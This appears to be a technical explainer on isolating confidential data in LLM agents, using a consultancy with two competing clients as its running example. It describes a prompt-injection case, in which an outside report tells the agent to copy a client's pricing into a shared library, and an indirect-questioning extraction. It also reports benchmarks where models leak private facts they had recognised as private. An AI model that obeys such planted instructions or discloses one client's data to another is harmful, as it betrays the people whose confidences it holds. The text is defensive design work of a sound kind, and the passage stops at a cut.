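# Context compartments for LLM agents that handle confidential data

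## What a context compartment is and what it protects against

A context compartment is a separate working context for an AI agent. It holds only data that the agent may use together and that the same people may see. Organisations need compartments when one agent works with confidential material from several clients, patients or departments, and someone entitled to see one set of data must not learn what is in another. Most of the ideas come from older work on computer security. The new component is the language model, which reads everything in its context as one stretch of text and can repeat any part of it.

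An LLM agent is a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) that ordinary software, called the harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model text, and the model returns a message or a request to use a tool, such as a file search or an email program. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The model keeps nothing between calls, so at each step it has only its training and the text the harness has just sent, which is called its context window.

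### How the context fills

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of the loop as a formula. The model f samples its next action a from

a ~ f( · | p, Tr, M )

where p is the user's prompt, Tr is the trajectory (every earlier action, each with the result that came back) and M is memory that lasts across tasks and sessions. Memory includes the operator's standing instructions, the user's preferences and summaries of old conversations. Text that the model wrote itself counts as input too, once it is in the trajectory.

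Suppose a consultant asks an agent for a pricing memo. At the first step, the context holds the standing instructions and the request. A search then adds four documents, followed by a spreadsheet. By the tenth step, the model is reading all of these along with its own drafts. Everything stays in the context unless the harness removes or shortens it, so a document the agent opened at step two for a single figure is still there at step ten, when the agent writes an email to someone else.

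Data that an agent stores during one task can reach a later one. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, describes an agent that retrieves and saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when the user mentions "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Girrens and Wang worry about a fraudulent bank account hidden in the invoice, but a confidential fact can carry over in the same way.

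### Two kinds of boundary

To make a compartment, the builder first divides the data into scopes. A scope is a body of data, such as one client's files, under one rule about who may see it. The people who may learn that data are the scope's reader set. The harness then restricts a context to permitted scopes and gives it defined channels through which data can enter and leave.

Software enforces an external boundary by keeping forbidden data out of the model's context. The model cannot repeat a figure that was never in its context or its training, however clever the question. With an in-context boundary, the harness supplies two clients' files together, with an instruction such as "do not discuss one client's affairs with the other's team", and the model has to keep them apart. It has to avoid disclosing confidential figures to the wrong team in every message and every tool call, and how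 often models manage that has to be tested by experiment.

External compartments also have drawbacks. They prevent useful comparisons across scopes, and they are only as reliable as the permissions and code that enforce them.

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys work available up to June 2026 and describes a move towards external boundaries among designers of agent systems. The work it covers uses several names (privilege separation, typed interfaces, virtualisation) for a common idea, that designers should make boundaries explicit and enforce them in the structure of the system instead of relying on the prompt alone. The survey places failures at five interfaces, where the agent meets its user, its tools, the execution of its actions, other agents and the outside environment. Each interface has a contract that fixes how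 much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass. A transfer across an interface is a violation only if it exceeds the contract. This definition suits a compartment, which has to let some results out to be useful.

The survey bases its case for structural enforcement on a reading of many designs, but it does not measure how well such enforcement works compared with instructions. None of its five interfaces lies between two users of the same agent, so a leak from one client's team to another's has to count as a failure somewhere else, such as at a search tool that returned more than its scope allowed.

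### Arden, Birch and four ways to leak

For example, a consultancy might run one agent for all its staff. Two of its clients, Arden and Birch, are competitors. Ana advises Arden, Ben advises Birch, and each may read their own client's files. Pia, the partner, may read both clients' files, and all three may read a shared methods library of templates and general lessons. Birch plans to cut its prices in March. How could Ana find out about the plan?

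Even without an attack, the agent might tell Ana about the price cut. If one context serves everybody, she could ask for a market outlook and the agent might mention the cut to make its answer more thorough. Siu and colleagues describe the same fault in a customer-service agent that loads one customer's balance and mentions it while answering another. An external boundary stops this oversharing in Ana's own sessions because Birch's plan is not in the context. It doesn't stop it in a session where Pia has both clients' files open and asks for a note to Ana. Both scopes are legitimately in that context, so only a check on the outgoing note can catch the slip.

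Ana might also try to get it from the agent indirectly. She asks whether a February launch would be wise given what competitors are planning, then asks follow-up questions about the answer. This works best where the agent opens the file store under its own account, which can read every client's folder. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy because it uses its own wide permissions for a user who lacks them. Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. An external boundary prevents this if the tools act with Ana's permissions and not the agent's. It can't stop her from drawing conclusions from things she is allowed to read, such as a new template called "Responding to a competitor's price cut" that was added to the methods library in February.

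A third party might redirect the agent by prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction. For example, a market report from outside might contain an instruction for any agent to copy the current client's pricing plans into the methods library. In Ana's session, this can expose Arden's plans at worst. In Ben's session, the context rightly holds Birch's plans. If the model follows the instruction and the harness lets it write to the library, Ana can read Birch's plans the next morning. The external boundary therefore limits an injection to the scopes in the context it reaches, and restricting where that context may write provides the rest of the defence.

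Software faults can also expose confidential data, even when the model behaves perfectly. A developer might build one search index for both clients and forget the client filter on one query, or a cache might serve Ben's answer to Ana because she typed the same question. An external boundary doesn't prevent these leaks because the fault is in the boundary itself. Builders can only limit the damage by using separate stores with separate credentials, so that one mistake exposes less than it would in a common store that relies on a filter.

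### What the pattern inherits

The oldest idea in context compartments is need-to-know. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes how military labelling applies it. Each document has a classification, such as "secret", and a set of categories. Each person has a clearance and a need-to-know, which is the set of categories open to that person. Reading a document requires both a high enough clearance and the right categories. Ana and Ben may be equally senior and equally trusted, but Ana still can't read Birch's files because their category isn't open to her. Context compartments adopt the category part of this scheme.

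Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) began the mathematical model that those labels belong to. The model pairs the reading rule with a writing rule called the *-property ("star property"). A process may write only to a place whose classification is at least as high as that of everything it has read, and whose categories include all of theirs. The rule guards against Trojan horses, which are programs with a hidden function that their users would not have chosen. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that typical operating systems could not stop a user with a lower clearance from using one to trick a Top Secret user into releasing Top Secret information. Prompt injection recreates that situation, because Ben is honest and authorised but the process working for him may follow instructions in a stranger's document. Under the *-property, a context that has read Birch's files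 cannot write to the methods library at all. The rule is dependable because applying it requires no judgement about what the text says, but for the same reason it also blocks a harmless lesson about running workshops.

Brewer and Nash wanted to model a market analyst whose firm serves competing companies, a situation that military labels did not capture well. They group company datasets into conflict-of-interest classes and allow each person to read at most one dataset from each class. An analyst can start with any dataset, but one who has opened Oil Company A's files can still open a bank's files and can no longer open Oil Company B's. The system therefore has to record what each person has read. Brewer and Nash also noticed an indirect leak. One analyst could read Oil Company A's data and write some of it into the bank's file, where a second analyst, who covers the bank and Oil Company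 B, could read it. To prevent this, they add a write rule that confines each company's raw information to its own dataset but lets sanitised information, disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from, circulate freely.

The methods library is a sanitised dataset of this kind. Brewer and Nash assume that sanitisation works and do not address the problem of inference, so the consultancy has to ensure that its own sanitisation works.

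A strict Chinese wall would bar Pia from reading both clients' files. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule binds the person, because if it bound only a person paired with a program, anyone could read two competitors' files by using two programs. A firm whose regulator demands a real Chinese wall therefore cannot comply by giving Pia two contexts. Where the firm may lawfully let her supervise both accounts, the rule is still useful if it applies to each context instead of each analyst. Once a context holds Birch's files, Arden's stay out unless Pia deliberately opens a joint session. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. Contexts are far easier to add than analysts, so this requirement hardly constrains an agent.

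A program can leak data through more than the files it reads and writes. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed nothing to the program's owner. He remarked that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a malfunction, which at least leaves wrong output as evidence. His list of possible leaks includes memory the program keeps between calls, permanent files, temporary files and messages. It also includes less obvious routes, such as the amount on the bill, the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once, and the load the program puts on the machine, which another program can measure. He used the term "covert" for channels like machine load, which nobody meant for communication.

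Two of Lampson's rules apply to agents almost unchanged. A confined program must be memoryless, so a context that worked on Birch must not carry notes into a session for Ana. Any program that a confined program calls must also be confined or trusted, which for an agent includes every tool and helper agent. Lampson thought that closing covert channels completely might take a lot of resources, and suggested limiting their capacity where the customer can accept some leakage.

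Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, supply the strictest statement of what all these rules are for. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does has any effect on what the second group can see. Their test is a thought experiment on histories. Let w be any sequence of commands by any users, and let w∖G be the same sequence with every command by group G struck out. Then G does not interfere with Ana if, for every w,

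what Ana sees after w = what Ana sees after w∖G.

If G is everyone who works on Birch, the property fails whenever the agent gives Ana a different answer because Ben was at work that morning, even if the answer contains none of Birch's data. Because a language model samples its output at random, in practice the probabilities of Ana's possible answers have to be the same with and without G's activity. The property also fails once Ben is allowed to publish a lesson in the methods library, so a working firm needs authorised exceptions, which security researchers call declassification. Goguen and Meseguer expressly leave out the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, such as what Ana might conclude from a suggestive template.

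### Disclosures that suit their setting

All of these models restrict who may receive a piece of data. In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a finer standard called contextual integrity, under which a disclosure is proper when it follows the norms of the setting where the information was first shared. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, who it is about, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose Birch tells Ben about the price cut so that Ben can advise on it. Ben may discuss it with Pia, who supervises him. Telling Ana would break the terms on which Birch told him, even though she works for the same firm and may have signed the same confidentiality agreement.

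Some disclosures also violate the standard even though every access rule permits them. Ben may read Birch's payroll to model its costs. If the agent puts a named employee's salary in a slide for Birch's sales team, it has misused data that it was allowed to have in its context. A compartment enforces the part of these norms that can be specified in software in advance, mainly who may read the data. The rest still depends on the model's judgement or on a person who checks the slide before it is shared.

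### A definition of data isolation

Siu and colleagues turn the question of readers into a test for each action of an agent. They define four security properties. Three concern whether the agent pursues an authorised task, whether each action serves that task, and whether its instructions come from an authenticated source. The fourth is data isolation. Let x be the content that an action sends out, L(x) the set of sources it came from, and R the set of permitted pairs of source and destination. The action respects data isolation if

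(s, s′) ∈ R for every source s in L(x) and every destination s′.

When the agent tells Ana about the price cut, L(x) contains Birch's files and the destination is Ana. The pair (Birch's files, Ana) is not in R, so the action violates data isolation. It does so even if the other three properties hold, meaning that Ana is properly logged in, her request is legitimate and the sentence helps with her task. Sending Ana a paragraph that blends Arden's data with Birch's also violates data isolation, because every source must have a pair with the destination in R. The same paragraph can be sent to Pia. The methods library needs its own entry as a destination, and (Birch's files, methods library) has to stay out of R because Ana reads what is put there. The paper uses the same graph to record that a user may access a calendar and that data may flow to a user. The arrow between person and data points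 in opposite directions in these two cases, so a builder should be careful about what a pair means.

Siu and colleagues present L as an ideal function and say that computing it would require tracking how information flows through a neural network, which remains an open problem. Nobody can reliably list the documents that shaped a given sentence in a model's output. A compartment avoids the problem by treating every source that has entered the context as a source of everything that comes out. In Ana's sessions, the sources are Arden's files and the methods library, both of which may flow to her, so her replies pass without anyone examining them. In Pia's joint session, every message to Ana is blocked until somebody authorises it, even one that only moves a meeting to Tuesday.

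Siu and colleagues found few defences that address data isolation, and they describe the existing ones, which confine whole contexts, as coarse. Their framework assumes one agent acting for one authenticated user. The consultancy has three users with different rights, and its agent may hand work to other agents, so R would have to record who may act for whom as well as what data may flow where.

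## Deciding which data may share a context

Before writing any code, the builder lists the data the agent can reach and the reader set for each entry. For the consultancy, the list includes the methods library, Arden's files and Birch's files, as well as data that people tend to forget, such as calendar entries, saved drafts, cached search results and the agent's notes from earlier sessions. The reader sets should come from contracts and the firm's confidentiality rules. Folder permissions are a poor substitute because they often give access to more people than should have it.

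The builder then decides which items may share a context. Two items may do so only if whoever needs the result is allowed to read both. Some items must be kept in separate contexts even though the same people may read them. For instance, Birch supplied its payroll on terms that keep it out of the context where the agent drafts slides for Birch's sales team.

### What to divide by

Few organisations write a reader set for every document by hand. They usually divide data by a unit that their software already has, but every common unit fails to separate some data that should be kept apart.

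| Unit | What shares a context | What the unit fails to separate |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant (one customer of the software supplier) | Everything the consultancy holds | Arden's data from Birch's |
| User | Everything one person may read | Both clients' data in Pia's contexts, and what she learned alone from what she learned in a group |
| Project | Everything about one client | Birch's payroll from its other files |
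| Conversation audience | Everything recorded in front of the same people | Two matters that the same people discuss |
| Task | Everything one job needs | Scopes that the job itself combines |

Tagging an agent's memory by user can expose what someone told it in private. Suppose Pia tells the agent privately that she means to take Ben off the Birch account. An hour later, with Ben in the conversation, she gives it the new project budget. If the memory tags both facts "Pia", a search under her tag returns both the next time she and Ben use the agent together. Liu (2026) makes this objection to products that tag memory by user in *Authorization Before Context*, and proposes tagging each fact with the audience present when it was recorded. The first fact is then tagged {Pia} and the second {Ben, Pia}, and a fact enters a later conversation only if everyone now present was in its audience.

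Labeling data by audience has gaps too. If Ben and Pia also advise a brewery, its information and Birch's carry the same label, so the label doesn't stop the agent from mixing them. The rule can also block too much. If Pia tells Ana about an office closure on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, the agent holds one item for {Ana, Pia} and another for {Ben, Pia}, and neither may enter a conversation among all three. Liu accepts this because the agent would have to interpret the content to work out that everyone already knows, and a wrong interpretation would leak information.

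Whatever the unit, it has to cover every store that feeds the context. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives a case study of OpenClaw, a framework in which one personal agent serves several people over different messaging channels. Each person had a separate transcript, but a shared memory of facts, daily logs and a search index went into every model call, so the separate transcripts did little to keep people's data apart. The case study replaces the single agent with four isolated ones, one for each trust relationship. They share no files and communicate through one monitored tool.

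The consultancy does best to separate files by project and what people tell the agent by audience, and to start a fresh context for each task so that information left over from one task does not reach the next.

### The intersection rule

Let r(i) be the reader set of item i. A context C that has taken in items 1 to n has the permitted readers

r(C) = r(1) ∩ r(2) ∩ … ∩ r(n),

which means the people who appear in every one of those sets. The agent may send output from C only to people in r(C). As in the test for data isolation, everything in the context counts as a source of whatever comes out.

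Pia opens a session and asks the agent to prepare for a partners' meeting. It reads the library, then Arden's files, then Birch's:

- After the library: {Ana, Ben, Pia}
- After Arden's files: {Ana, Ben, Pia} ∩ {Ana, Pia} = {Ana, Pia}
- After Birch's files: {Ana, Pia} ∩ {Ben, Pia} = {Pia}

After the second read, the agent can still write to Ana but not to Ben. It can't save a lesson in the methods library either, because Ben reads it. After the third read, it can write only to Pia, so it can't send Ana even a note about Arden's own affairs.

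Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, build this rule into a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls. They label each context with its reader set and a trust level, which is the lowest level of anything the context has taken in. They prove that only the running intersection matters, so the order of reading doesn't affect the final label. The reader set can only shrink, because an intersection never adds names. Each narrowing of the label removes at least one name or lowers the trust level by at least one step, so U people and T trust levels allow at most U + T − 1 narrowings, or four with three people and two levels.

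Even with that bound, a single read can remove everyone but Pia from the people the context may report to. If two items have no reader in common, the intersection is empty, and a context that reads both can report to nobody. A builder who finds an empty intersection before building the system knows that those items must never share a context.

### Label creep

Pia's session shows label creep, in which fewer people are permitted to read a context as it takes in more restricted data. She may have needed Birch's files for only one figure at nine o'clock, but because the agent read them, it still can't message Ana at eleven. Any note the agent saves also carries the label {Pia} into the next session that opens it.

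Kravchenko and colleagues prove that when a message is blocked because its recipient is outside the reader set, reading more data can't clear the block. Someone with authority has to approve the message, or trusted software has to transform the data into a form with a wider label. The agent could also have avoided the narrowing by reading Birch's files in a disposable side context. Agents can complete far fewer tasks when they have no way to clear blocks. On 20 simulated corporate tasks, run repeatedly with GPT-5.6 Luna, the full system completed 88% of attempts (176 of 200). Completion fell to 35% when Kravchenko and colleagues removed the component that works out how to clear a blocked call. They chose tasks that strain cumulative labels, so the drop should be smaller in ordinary office work.

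Some of the narrowing is unnecessary, because the model may read a document and not use it. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when open-source programs call language models. They counted an input as used if the output copied or reworked it, or if it determined a decision in the output. The models did not use 12% to 14% of inputs, but the standard cautious method still attaches those inputs' labels to the output. On a single call, most of the narrowing comes from inputs the model used. The unnecessary narrowing grows when an agent carries the same documents through dozens of steps.

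Sightline uses the model's attention, the internal weights with which it draws on earlier text, to estimate which inputs the model used. In a test with a small agent (Qwen3-8B), it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows on average. A single miss can be more serious than that average suggests, because it could let Birch's price cut reach Ana. Xu and colleagues also prove that an input that receives little attention can still decide the output, so low attention never proves that a document had no influence. They calibrate the miss rate on past calls, and it holds only if future calls resemble them. Such an estimator could help Pia choose which blocked messages to approve, but it isn't reliable enough to approve them itself.

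### One label per session or one per item

Label creep is worst when a system gives everything from a session the same label. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a design for an operating system for agents, gives the example of a session that contains a user preference (trusted and public), a private email (trusted and secret) and an excerpt from a web page (untrusted and public). The safe combined label is untrusted and secret, which fits none of the three. If the agent stores its memories of the session under that label, it can't use the preference in a public reply or rely on the email when it needs trusted information.

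AgentKernel labels each memory separately instead. It divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts candidate memories and finds the segments that support each one. It then searches for the least restrictive label whose sources still support the memory, within a set tolerance for lost usefulness. This search can return several labels, none stricter than the others. For instance, a fact found in both the email and the web page could be labeled trusted but secret, or public but untrusted, depending on which source the system relies on.

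Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an item label can understate the restrictions on data, which a session-wide label never does. This happens whenever the system assigns a memory to the wrong segments, and an attacker can write text that blurs where one source ends and another begins. They argue for accepting this tradeoff and point to later checks on tool calls, but they don't measure how often the system assigns memories incorrectly.

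Item labels record the sources that support a memory's wording, but once a model has read all the data, a source can affect its decision without supporting any of the wording. In *When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (2026) put two clients with opposing goals into one conversation with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and asked it to choose for one of them. They counted only decisions in which the model served that client correctly when given that client's context alone. With both clients in the conversation, the model departed from the current client's goal in 22% of 150 decisions. It chose the other client's preferred option in half of those cases and a compromise in the rest. When they blanked out the model's stored representations of the competing goal, its preferences moved back towards the current client, so the other client's goal had been influencing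 its choices. An item label on such a recommendation might list only the current client's documents. The experiment used 20 scenarios and one small model, so the 22% rate does not predict how often this happens in other systems.

The same gap exists when confidential data determines whether the agent acts at all. If the agent reads Birch's plan and then sends Ana the message "wait until April", the message quotes nothing from Birch. Girrens and Wang close part of this gap in SPA, where every step inside a conditional branch takes on the restrictions of both the data that decided the branch and the data the step uses. This works because SPA's plan is an explicit program whose branches the software can identify. When a model makes a decision while generating ordinary text, the software has no branch to label.

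Item labels therefore belong on stored data, where the harness can use them to select what Ana's next session may contain. Once a model has read a set of items together, the safe label for anything it writes is the intersection of those items' labels.

### Harmless items that reveal a secret together

Intersection has a blind spot in the other direction. Suppose Ana may read the library template on responding to a competitor's price cut, a shared calendar that puts Ben at Birch for most of February, and a room booking he made under the title "March pricing". All three have the reader set {Ana, Ben, Pia}, and so does their intersection. Together they come close to giving away a plan that only Ben and Pia may know. For a set of items S, the intersection is only an upper limit:

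r(S) ⊆ the intersection of r(i) over all items i in S.

Security researchers call this the aggregation problem, and an agent makes it worse because it searches widely and is good at combining scattered facts.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemJoin, a benchmark that measures whether agents reveal secrets they infer by combining information from separate sessions. In one example, a user gives the agent an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory entry shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. When the user later asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, the agent may mention the counselling.

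MemJoin has 288 synthetic cases of this kind. The researchers accepted a case only if all three validators agreed that no single session revealed the secret and at least two recovered it from the full history. Six memory systems then stored the sessions in order and retrieved up to five records for the later task. The model Qwen3.5-9B wrote the answer under a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task did not require. A case counted as a disclosure only if at least two of three attempts linked the right person to the service, the place and the date.

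The model disclosed the secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. It did so in 22.9% of cases with the complete history in its context, and in none with no history. But with one memory system, A-Mem, 15 of the 40 disclosures came in cases where the model had kept the secret when it read the original conversations. Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models of 3 to 31 billion parameters, and every combination of model and memory system disclosed the secret in between 0.7% and 20.1% of cases.

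The secret was disclosed largely because the records could be linked. When Yang and colleagues replaced the names and identifiers that linked them, disclosure with the MemGPT memory system fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, counting only cases where the service, place and date all remained visible. A scan of each record for sensitive values would have found the same values before and after the replacement.

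The cases are synthetic and language models judged the answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens to real users. The scoring is also strict, since an answer that names the service and the person but not the date does not count. More importantly, the answering model completed only 14% to 20% of the tasks even with retrieved memory, so it is hard to tell what a more capable agent would disclose.

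The Chinese wall addresses a related danger by making what an analyst may open next depend on what that analyst has already read. A builder can apply this kind of rule to contexts. Kravchenko and colleagues let a tool run only if a given event has not yet been logged, so the tool that opens Arden's files could be blocked after a read of Birch's files is logged. Their log covers the main context and all its side contexts, so an agent could not evade the wall by opening the second client's files in a new branch.

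But Brewer and Nash could name their dangerous combinations in advance, because a firm knows which of its clients compete. In MemJoin, when the booking code arrives, nobody knows that a directory entry will later explain it. All the clues also come from one user's sessions, so dividing the data by user or by client doesn't separate them. For combinations the firm can foresee, the builder should specify a smaller reader set for the whole group. For the rest, the main protection is to let less data into the context. When Yang and colleagues limited retrieval to one record, disclosure fell to zero with both memory systems they tested, but task completion also fell, from 20.1% to 13.2% with A-Mem.

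### The cost of dividing too finely

Giving every conversation its own sealed context can keep an agent from finding relevant facts it is allowed to use. Liu (2026) measured this loss in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, using 10,000 synthetic histories of conversations among several people. With a separate memory for each session, the top five search results contained 74.0% of the relevant facts that the people present were entitled to see. A shared store with an audience label on each item raised this to 97.2%. Without labels, the shared store found only 67.4%, because facts about other people took up places in the results. Labels therefore improved recall as well as confidentiality. However, Liu wrote the histories to include facts that people needed across conversations, and all the methods found about the same amount on three question sets written by other researchers. The loss from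 separating sessions depends on how much of the work carries over from one conversation to another.

Dividing data into many small contexts also duplicates work. If neither Ana's context nor Ben's can add a lesson to the library, the firm solves the same problem once for Arden and again for Birch. People also end up moving information between contexts by hand, without labels.

Separating contexts can also cause violations. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) tests workflows across 17 agents in seven departments, where each agent has only its own department's rules. Across eight leading models, violations were concentrated where data crossed from one department to another and the receiving agent lacked the rules that applied to the data. The tools in this test returned no policy information with the data, so the result supports sending labels with any data that crosses a boundary and drawing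 no more boundaries than the rules require.

The following procedure leads to the coarsest division that still meets those rules:

1. Put items with the same reader set and the same terms of use into one scope. They can't narrow each other's readers, so separating them gains nothing unless they form a dangerous combination.
2. List the agent's regular tasks, with the scopes each one needs and the people who receive the result.
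3. Intersect the reader sets for each task. If every recipient is in the intersection, one context is enough. If not, split the task or name a person who can approve the release.
4. Add the combinations that must not meet despite passing this test, such as competing clients or facts that reveal a secret together.
5. For every boundary that remains, name the rule that would fail without it. Remove the boundary if there is none.

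For the consultancy, this gives four scopes: the library, Arden's files, Birch's general files and Birch's payroll. Ana's usual context holds the library and Arden's files. Ben's holds the library and Birch's general files, and he opens the payroll only for cost modelling. Pia works on one client at a time and, when she needs a comparison, opens a joint session whose output can go only to her. The firm has to work out the scopes again when its people or contracts change. If a junior analyst joins the Birch team and may see Birch's marketing plans but not its pricing, Birch's general files no longer have a single reader set, and the firm has to divide that scope.

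## Whether a model can keep scopes apart inside one context

Every external boundary inconveniences the consultancy, for example by requiring a second session or blocking a message. An in-context boundary would be less inconvenient, but it works only if the model reliably leaves out of each message anything the recipient isn't allowed to see. Researchers have tested this often enough to give rough error rates.

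### Knowing, refusing and leaving out

A model may correctly answer no when asked whether Ana should learn about Birch's price cut, and it may refuse when Ana asks for Birch's plans outright. Neither response shows that the model will leave the price cut out when Ana asks for a market outlook and nobody has mentioned confidentiality. Most of Ana's requests will be ordinary ones like this.

Older models sometimes revealed information even when they recognised it as private. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an early benchmark in which GPT-3.5 revealed secrets 95% of the time and GPT-4 did so 22% of the time. In one failure, the model wrote a to-do list after a meeting and reminded Alice to attend her own surprise party. In half of the disclosures, the model acknowledged that the matter was private.

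Refusing harmful requests is also a separate ability from handling private information appropriately. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) two models on small datasets of emotional or customer-support conversations. The models became about a fifth less accurate at choosing the appropriate action in scenarios that involved private information, but their scores on AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious requests, changed by at most 2%. So if a supplier shows that its model refuses harmful requests, a builder still knows little about what the model will put in Ana's market outlook.

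### How CIMemories tests ordinary tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models leave facts out of everyday messages. For each of ten invented people, a program generated a name, age and address, and a language model then wrote facts about three events in the person's life, such as a promotion or an affair. These facts covered nine areas, including health, finance and legal matters. A profile holds 147 facts on average. The researchers also wrote 49 tasks by hand, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. The tested model receives a list of every fact about one person, followed by one task, and writes the message.

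The researchers asked GPT-5 to decide which facts belonged in which message by labelling each fact as necessary or inappropriate for each task. GPT-5 answered ten times in each of three roles, which ranged from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone who hardly cares about it. The researchers scored a pair of fact and task only if all the answers agreed. An average task had about 7 necessary facts and 84 inappropriate ones. No person checked each label, so some disclosures that count as violations might not trouble a real user, although requiring all the answers to agree should remove most doubtful cases. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so any inappropriate fact it leaked was one it had consistently labelled inappropriate for that task.

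The violation score counts facts that ever leak. For each fact a, let V(a) be 1 if the fact appears in any of n responses to any task where it is inappropriate, and 0 otherwise. Then

Violation@n = the average of V(a) over all facts that some task should leave out.

If a response reveals a fact with probability p, then n independent responses reveal it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The score therefore measures the worst outcome for each fact and rises with the number of responses. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes. Both scores are needed because a model could avoid every violation by writing nothing. A second language model judged the messages and counted a fact only if the message stated its whole value, so hints and partial figures did not count.

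Mireshghallah and colleagues ran each task five times with eight models:

| Model | Facts that leaked at least once (Violation@5) | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3 70B Instruct | 44% | 54% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct v0.3 | 57% | 47% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least, but it also left out more necessary information than any other model. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts on a single task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when each task was run five times. Identical prompts produced different leaks, so one run without leaks is weak evidence that the next will have none.

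Many of the leaks came from sharing too much detail about a relevant subject. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the financial facts the office needed, but also leaked 14% of the financial facts it should have withheld. Other leaks are harder to explain, such as a lease negotiation message that told the landlord the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended.

Stricter instructions reduced both GPT-5's violations and its completeness. The strictest prompt told the model to put privacy above everything else and include only facts the task could not be done without. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better, but the gains eventually levelled off. Reasoning before answering helped more, lowering violations in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model with almost no loss of completeness. When the researchers gradually added inappropriate facts while holding the number of necessary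 ones constant, GPT-5's violations rose steadily and its completeness stayed the same. That is a reason to keep Birch's files out of Ana's context even if the model handles most of them well.

### Later models

Newer models still make these mistakes. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduces 265 scenarios in which a team shares one agent system for work such as scheduling, assigning jobs or discharging hospital patients. In each scenario, rules determine the right decision, and the agent can reach it without using any inappropriate fact. In the setup closest to a shared context, a single model receives everybody's data and a strict privacy instruction. It summarizes the facts relevant to the task, then decides from that summary.

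The researchers scored the summary. GPT-6 Astra included 19% of the inappropriate facts in at least one of three runs, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 39% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% for Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, at just under 50%. Claude Fable 5.1 also made the most correct decisions (83%), so doing the task well did not ensure that a model left out inappropriate facts. These rates are not directly comparable with those from CIMemories, because a fact in the summary might never have reached an outside reader, but they do show that the model treated the fact as usable.

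GPT-5.6 Sol included only 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but it included 36% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical appointment behind a colleague's absence, and 43% of facts that looked relevant but that the rules excluded. The consultancy depends most on the instruction to leave out Birch's price cut when Ana asks for a market outlook. The price cut would then be the most relevant fact in the context, so the instruction would be least likely to work.

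*CI-Work* (Fu et al., 2026), a benchmark of office workflows, found violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9% among leading models. More useful models often committed more violations.

Developers have started to measure this behaviour themselves. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* includes an evaluation of contextual privacy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and this applies equally to privacy tests. A builder should ask any supplier how many tasks its privacy test covered, how often it repeated them and whether the forbidden facts were relevant to the work.

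### Marking the partitions

A builder could also put Arden's files under one heading and Birch's under another. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on *PersistBench* (Pulipaka and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the failures that long-term memory causes. In each of the benchmark's 200 leakage cases, the model receives stored facts about a user and a question about a different area of the user's life. The model fails if an unrelated memory inappropriately influences its answer.

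Hannoon and colleagues used a separate language model to sort the list of memories under headings such as health, finance or employment, leaving the memories and the tested models unchanged. Across seven models, eleven fixed headings lowered the leakage rate by 5.7 percentage points on average. Letting the sorter add its own headings lowered it by 8.8 points on average and helped every model. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, went from 69% to 55%. Adding subheadings helped less, with an average drop of 4.2 points. With the sorter's own headings, failures to use a relevant memory also fell, from 23.3% to 20.7%, so the improvement didn't come from ignoring memory altogether.

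But the average leakage rate with a plain list was 56.2%, so models still failed in nearly half of the cases under the best layout. Removing memories that weren't similar to the question cut leakage much further, to 24.4%, but this filter was so crude that failures to use a relevant memory rose to 71.3%. A filter based on who may read each item would not lose relevant memories in the same way, because it doesn't have to guess what is relevant.

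Headings worked best when the memory and the question clearly belonged to different areas. Arden's and Birch's files concern the same market and often the same products, so the benefit could well be smaller for them. Headings are still worth having in Pia's joint sessions because they add almost no overhead, but they don't restrict anything, since the model reads the text under both headings.

### What training can achieve

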